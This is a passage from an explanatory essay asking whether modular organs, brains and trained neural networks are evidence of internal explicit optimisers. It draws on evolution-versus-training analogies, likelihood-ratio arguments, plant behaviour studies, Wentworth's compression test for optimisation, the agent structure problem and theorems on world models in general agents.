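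- Another reader pointed out that humans built steam engines without generations of breeding better steam-engine builders, which a bundle of fixed rules could not have done. Vendrov puts more weight on culture, which lets people accumulate knowledge over generations. But someone still has to come up with each improvement, so culture does not remove the need for search.
- Simple behaviours may correspond to a larger share of all possible settings of the weights, which would make gradient descent more likely to find them even though it never measures the length of a description. Vendrov doubts that the simplicity gradient descent favours is the same as a short description.

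The first two disagreements are largely about the word "search". Even a small search guided by many rules would count in the sense used for organs and brains. Vendrov's argument then gives a reason to expect trained networks to do little search, rather than none.

Later language models have also weakened the assumption that a model uses a fixed amount of computation. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can use more computation on a harder problem, and it can propose and compare options in the text. Anyone who examines only the calculations behind a single word might miss such a search.

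### Where training differs from evolution

A trained network can show that a combination of modules and goals is possible. How much evidence it gives that the combination is likely in organisms depends partly on how closely training resembles evolution.

Standard training has no equivalent of the connection costs that may have made brains more modular. Han and colleagues therefore argue that energy costs are not necessary for specialisation. They suggest that separate sets of neurons prevent different kinds of reasoning from interfering with one another, and prevent learning in one area from damaging another. They did not test this explanation, and it does not rule out a role for such costs in brains. It may be compatible with Béna and Goodman's finding that scarcity encourages specialisation, because even a large language model may have limited capacity relative to the variety of text it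 has to predict.

Another difference between evolution and training is that natural selection depends on useful mutations arising, whereas gradient descent adjusts all the weights in small steps, each of which has to reduce the error. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay, argues that this makes optimisers easier for evolution to produce than for training. An optimiser has to repeat the same steps many times. A gene can help to build a neuron that fires repeatedly, so a single mutation might introduce a useful loop. Most language models use each weight only once on the way from input to output, so they would need to learn a separate copy of those steps for each repetition.

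The essay excludes networks that reuse their weights, as the Sokoban networks do at every update. Language models also have a kind of loop, because they run again for each new piece of text and read what they have already written. The author stopped writing after finding a study in which simple networks had learned a form of gradient descent, but later decided that the case was too specialised to refute the argument.

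Evolution also differs from gradient descent in that it has to encode brains in a genome. The human genome contains about three billion DNA letters, which a computer could store in about 750 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and recording even one bit for each would take more than 10,000 times as much space. The genome therefore cannot specify each connection, so evolution has to rely on compact rules for growth and learning. Vendrov thinks this limit, called the *genomic bottleneck*, pushed evolution towards search, and that gradient descent lacks this pressure because training sets every weight directly. One of his readers thought he overestimated the bottleneck, because search is useful enough to explain human success without it.

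The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks that training a neural network is more like the learning a person does within one lifetime than like the evolution of the human species. His reason is that evolution could influence human values only indirectly, by shaping how people learn and what they find rewarding, whereas gradient descent directly changes the circuits that produce a network's behaviour.

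## How strongly modularity supports explicit optimisers

Organs, brains and trained networks all provide examples of modules without goals. Modularity could still be evidence for explicit optimisers if it is more common in organisms that contain one than in those that don't. The strength of the evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

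### How far the estimate should move

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 unfamiliar species contain an explicit optimiser, and that distinct organs are found in 90 per cent of those 200 species and 80 per cent of the other 800. Then 180 species with an explicit optimiser have distinct organs, and so do 640 species without one. The probability that a species with distinct organs contains an explicit optimiser is therefore 180 out of 820, or about 22 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for all the species.

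The estimate rises by only two percentage points because organs are nearly as common in species without optimisers (80 per cent) as in species with them (90 per cent), which gives a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or 1.125. We therefore cannot conclude from the 90 per cent alone that organs and optimisers tend to occur together.

A more direct test would look for candidate plans inside the animal and check whether altering a suspected goal changes which plan it follows. Suppose 80 per cent of species with an explicit optimiser would pass this test, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Then 160 species with an explicit optimiser and 80 without one would pass, so a pass would raise the estimated chance of an explicit optimiser to 160 in 240, or about 67 per cent. The devaluation test and the experiments on the fly's steering circuit come closer to this test than anatomy does, although they test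 for a represented goal and not for search.

### Why ten organs are not ten observations

If the distinct organs in a body were independent pieces of evidence, their likelihood ratios would multiply, and counting enough organs could make someone almost certain that an animal contains an explicit optimiser. An initial estimate of 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Ten organs with a ratio of 1.125 each would multiply those odds by 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.25, giving odds of 3.25 to 4, or a probability of about 45 per cent. Fifty organs would raise the probability to about 99 per cent.

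It is a mistake to treat the organs as independent, because the same pressures, such as the pressure to limit connections, act on all the organs of a body, and many of the same genes control their development. Once we know that a species has a distinct heart, we should expect it to have other distinct organs too. Suppose that 95 per cent of species with one distinct organ have nine more, whether or not they contain an explicit optimiser. Finding the other nine then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the estimate stays at 22 per cent.

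Counting each species as separate evidence leads to the same problem. Dogs, cats and humans have similar hearts because they inherited them from a common ancestor, so their hearts are closer to one observation than to three. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein pointed out in 1985 that ignoring shared ancestry can make conclusions from comparisons between species look much better supported than they are.

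### Organisms with organs but no brain

Lineages that evolved their organs separately are closer to independent observations. The last common ancestor of animals and land plants was a single cell that lived more than a billion years ago. Plants have since evolved roots, stems, leaves and flowers, whose functions people can understand, and no plant has a brain. Kelp, which belongs to a third lineage, has a holdfast that grips the rock, a stalk and flat blades, and many kelps also have gas-filled floats. Among animals, mussels have a heart, gills and kidneys but only a few small clusters of nerve cells.

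Plants, kelp and mussels have distinct organs but no explicit optimiser. They are reasons to think that something like 80 per cent of species without an optimiser have distinct organs. Someone who thinks only of animals with large brains might guess 50 per cent. The likelihood ratio would then be 90/50, and finding organs would raise the estimated probability of an explicit optimiser from 20 to 31 per cent. If the right figure is 90 per cent instead, finding organs is no evidence of an optimiser.

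This reasoning assumes that plants do not contain explicit optimisers, but some plant behaviour makes that assumption less obvious. Roots of many species bend towards moisture, although Werth and Allchin (2020), in *Teleology's long shadow*, list the idea that plants grow roots towards water among misleading statements about purpose. Researchers have also found mutant plants that lack this response but still respond normally to gravity.

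Peas can also respond to risk. In 2016 Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients. The level was constant in one pot and varied in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high and more in the variable pot when it was low. Favouring the variable pot makes sense for a plant that cannot live on the average, since only that pot might give it enough. Nobody knows how the plants do it. In 2020 Kasey Markel tried and failed to replicate a bolder claim, that peas can learn to associate a breeze with light.

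Some plants may have something like a set point. Their side branches often grow at a fixed angle to gravity and return to it if someone tilts the plant. Suruchi Roychoudhry, Stefan Kepinski and colleagues reported in 2013 that the angle depends on two opposing tendencies, one bending the branch towards the vertical and the other bending it away. The angle is therefore more like the balance point in the toy model of body temperature than a stored target. Below ground, a plant does something like a search by growing many side roots and investing more in those that reach rich soil. Like the germinal centre, it keeps the better candidates without representing the outcome they serve.

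Nobody has shown that a plant scores candidate actions against a represented goal. If somebody did, plants would no longer be a counterexample, and the 80 per cent figure would have to be lower. But the evidence would come from experiments like the one with the divided roots, not from the fact that roots and leaves are separate organs.

### Which parts people notice

The argument's examples also depend on who chose them. Anyone listing organs will think of the heart and the liver before connective tissue, which runs through the whole body and has several functions. Biologists thought the thymus had little use until Jacques Miller showed in 1961 that the immune system needs it to develop. A list of organs with known functions would have omitted the thymus in 1950 and included it in 1970, so such a list partly reflects what biologists understand. It would look equally tidy whether or not the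 species had an explicit optimiser, which pushes the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

People also see purposes too readily, though not every statement of purpose is false. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* notes that explaining biological traits by their purpose, as in "eyes are for seeing", is uncontroversial. Such statements fit the weak reading of purpose, on which a part has a function. But people also accept statements of purpose that have no such justification.

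In *Means to an end*, Davenport and Coley (2025) asked 157 psychology students to judge nine false statements about the purposes of living and non-living things. Students who had to answer within two seconds accepted 5.86 of the nine on average, while those who had to wait ten seconds accepted 4.52. Even if students accepted every true statement of purpose, they would still accept about half of false ones like these when given time to think. Acceptance would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 2 as evidence that a statement is true, and about 1.5 under time pressure. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, since the false statements were misconceptions that people find tempting.

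Scientific training does not remove the tendency to explain nature by purpose. Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston tested 80 scientists at research universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT for *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013) (reported in Bostonia's *the natural design default*, 2013). Only some worked under time pressure. According to *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies*, a 2018 review, physical scientists and humanities scholars both accepted more unwarranted purpose-based explanations when they had to work fast. According to The Psychologist, the humanities scholars accepted fewer than college students, and no more than the physical scientists. This suggests that long education of any kind reduces the tendency, but specialised scientific knowledge adds little.

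The tendency may be useful. Werth and Allchin discuss the idea that wrongly suspecting an agent behind a threatening event usually does less harm than missing a real one. They also show how biologists' ordinary vocabulary can encourage mistakes. For example, textbooks describe hormones as messengers that travel to "target" cells, but a hormone drifts through the blood and collides with many cells before it meets one with a matching receptor. Biologists know that "target" is shorthand, but a reader who doesn't might conclude that something in the body represents where the hormone should go.

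Davenport and Coley had some of their students read a short text about where purpose-based explanations are appropriate. They expected the text to make students accept more false statements, but those who read it accepted 4.66 on average, compared with 5.55 for students who read an unrelated text.

### A test for whether something was optimised

A test that doesn't rely on an observer's sense of purpose would avoid this bias. John Wentworth proposes one in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar and the philosopher Steve Petersen. The test uses the shortest computer program that generates a description of an object. If that program has the form "find the x that scores highest on this objective, subject to these constraints", and is much shorter than any program of another form, Wentworth considers the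 object well modelled as optimised for that objective.

For example, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders in which to visit 20 towns, so recording one of them takes about 61 bits. If the order is the shortest route, someone with a map could work it out from the phrase "shortest route". Suppose the phrase takes 30 bits, which saves 31. If the order is only one of the thousand shortest, specifying which one takes another 10 bits, which reduces the saving to 21. Each bit saved roughly doubles the odds that somebody chose the order for its length instead of picking it at random, so 21 bits correspond to odds of about two million to one.

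Petersen offers the example of someone who spends decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into a sphere. Wentworth thinks the collected pieces have the purpose of fitting together, but did not have it while they were scattered among the world's other driftwood. If the collected pieces drift apart, the program needs more bits to specify their positions, and the "best x" description gradually loses its advantage. Wentworth would give the same answer if the perfect pile had washed ashore by chance, because his test depends only on the object's present state, unlike the selected-effect sense of function, which depends on history.

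Petersen raises several difficulties:

- A rock also has a short description, in terms of physics and the conditions in which it formed, but has no purpose. Wentworth replies that only the saving from a "best x" program counts, and only if it goes beyond what we already know. Otherwise everything would count as optimised, because physicists can write the laws of motion as a rule for minimising a quantity called action.
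- If the saving depends on what we already know, then the result depends on the observer. Wentworth accepts that people with different knowledge could reach different results.
- Showing that a heart is well described as optimised for pumping may not show that it is *supposed* to pump. Petersen wants an account of function that explains how a part can fail at its job.

Kumar's worry was nearly the opposite of Petersen's second point. He thought the test might be too objective. A hammer can be for driving nails or for holding a door open, and a single shortest program would hide that ambiguity. He and Petersen both suggested that several programs of similar length might describe the same object. Kumar also came to like the test's dependence on background knowledge, because it lets the result vary between observers without making it a matter of opinion.

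The difference between an optimised system and an optimiser, which Kumar draws at the start of the conversation, matters more for the argument from organs. The list of towns passes the compression test, but the paper it is written on does not search for anything. A bottle cap and a heart valve would probably pass too. Wentworth's own example is a neural network trained to play Go. Someone could describe most of what matters about its weights with the network's size, its training objective and some random detail, whether the network compared possible moves or only applied rules it had learned. Passing the test therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between explicit optimisers and other optimised systems.

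### How modules might help goals to evolve

A supporter of the argument could say that explicit optimisers need modularity to evolve. Suppose one part of an animal's brain represents what the animal needs and another works out how to get it. If the species' diet changes, selection can alter the first part without damaging the second. The same planning machinery can also serve hunger, thirst and mating, just as a rat can use one memory of a maze to find either food or water. In a brain where every connection affected both goals and plans, a mutation that gave the animal a useful new goal would probably impair its planning.

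Modules also make goals easier to find. Researchers could redirect a fly because an identifiable group of cells holds its goal direction. They could only partly control the maze-solving network, in which several channels tracked the goal. Looking for modules may therefore be a sensible way to start looking for goals, even if researchers can infer little from modules about whether goals exist.

This is a good reason to raise the 90 per cent in the worked example, but raising it has little effect. If 99 per cent of species with an explicit optimiser had distinct organs, finding organs would raise the estimate from 20 to about 24 per cent. Even a figure of 100 per cent would give 24, because so many species without an explicit optimiser have organs too. The change matters much more for a species *without* distinct organs:

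| Share of species with an explicit optimiser that have distinct organs | Estimate for a species with distinct organs | Estimate for a species without them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 11% |
| 99% | 24% | 1% |

If explicit optimisers almost always need modules, a lack of modules is strong evidence that a system has no explicit optimiser, but the presence of modules is still only weak evidence that it has one.

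Distinct organs are also only indirect evidence of a boundary between goals and planning, which this argument depends on. An experiment that found this boundary in a brain would have a much higher likelihood ratio, but that evidence would come from neuroscience, and the organs would add almost nothing to it.

### Whether goal-directed behaviour requires a goal inside

Behaviour might offer better evidence of explicit goals than anatomy does. If an animal reaches food by a short route in thousands of different mazes, the briefest description of its movements may be "the shortest path to food". This raises the question of whether the animal must contain a goal and a planner to behave this way. Alignment researchers call this the *agent structure problem*. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* defines it as whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them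 agents, usually including some kind of search.

Scott Garrabrant raised the question in a short post in 2019, and Wentworth described his own version of it in 2022. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, by a research group that works on the theory of agents, calls the claim that such behaviour probably implies such structure a "pre-formal conjecture". In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair sets out what a theorem would need:

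1. A set of *policies*, systems that receive observations and choose actions.
2. A varied set of environments in which to run every policy, and a measure of how well each performs.
3. A filter that removes the policies that perform badly.
4. A way to measure how closely the remaining policies resemble an agent with three parts: a model of the world, a planner that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values that selects among them.

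The environments have to be varied because simple ones have simple solutions. In a maze without loops, for example, a policy that always follows the left-hand wall will eventually find the exit without a map or a goal.

A *lookup table*, which lists an action for every possible sequence of observations, is a harder case. Such a table could reproduce the behaviour of any successful agent, at least for a limited time. It would perform exactly as well as the agent but contain no planner and no represented goal. A theorem can therefore infer agent-like structure from good behaviour only if it excludes lookup tables.

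Altair suggests two ways of doing this. One is to limit the length of a policy's description, since tables become enormous. If an animal received one of ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, the table would need 10²⁰ rows for the last step alone. The limit must still leave room for a working agent, because a ten-line program can't do much. The other way is to require success in new environments, where a fixed table has no row for what the agent encounters.

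Both conditions are plausible for evolved organisms. A genome cannot specify every connection in a brain, let alone hold a table of this size, and animals regularly face situations that their ancestors never met. But excluding tables still leaves many alternatives to explicit optimisers. Some are very short rules, such as keeping to the left-hand wall or the rule that guides *Portia* spiders around obstacles.

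Even a system that models the world and plans may have no separate part for each job. It could improve a plan by testing it against one guess about the world after another, without ever storing an overall view of the world. An anatomist looking for a separate world model or planner would find neither.

Altair says the problem is not yet a conjecture in the mathematical sense, because nobody has defined the main terms. He hopes for a result that would give the minimum amount of agent structure a system must have, based on its size, how long it has run and how well it has performed. He would find a disproof equally exciting.

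Behaviour can also make a system look less goal-directed than it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with a wrong map may fail to reach its destination even though every step makes sense on that map. The researchers therefore decoded a language model's map of a simple grid world from the model's internal activity and judged its moves against that map.

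### What a capable agent must know about its world

Mathematicians have made more progress on world models than on goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, which here means estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. The agents in the theorem receive a goal as an input and choose actions to achieve it. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences.

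The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot has a sticky button that works 30 per cent of the time. The researchers ask the robot to press it 100 times and get either at most 20 successes or more than 20, committing to one result with its first action. A competent robot will choose more than 20. If they change the number to 40, it will choose at most 40. Its choice switches at around 30, which reveals the probability of 30 per cent without anyone looking inside the robot. Doing the same for every state and action recovers the whole model.

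If *p* is the true probability, *n* is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle and *δ* is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in the estimate is at most:

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For *p* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and a perfect agent, the error is at most about 0.065. If the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the limit rises to about 0.092. Accuracy improves as the agent can pursue longer sequences of subgoals. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that considers only the next step does not need a world model. Their method worked in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, even with agents that failed completely at some goals.

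This result is stronger than the good regulator theorem, because even a regulator that always does the same thing can satisfy that theorem. It also gives some reason to expect world models in animals. Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal would need a world model if it had to solve such tasks at the first attempt because failure might kill it.

But the theorem does not show that an agent has a goal of its own, because the researchers supply the goals. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two existing methods. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour and a world model. Their own method infers the world model from behaviour and a goal, but for an unfamiliar organism, the goal is one of the things we want to discover.

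The theorem also does not show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model for anything in particular. The theorem covers every agent that performs well enough, including a gigantic lookup table with a separate set of rows for each goal. Researchers could recover the same probabilities from the table's choices, so the theorem does not solve the agent structure problem.

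*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state of their environment, provided their failure rate is below one half. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can achieve the goals in the proof by choosing one of the two outcomes with its first action and then moving at random. The first choice depends on accurate knowledge of the world, but the rest involves no planning. Cifuentes points out that the agent can even achieve a goal without knowing that it has.
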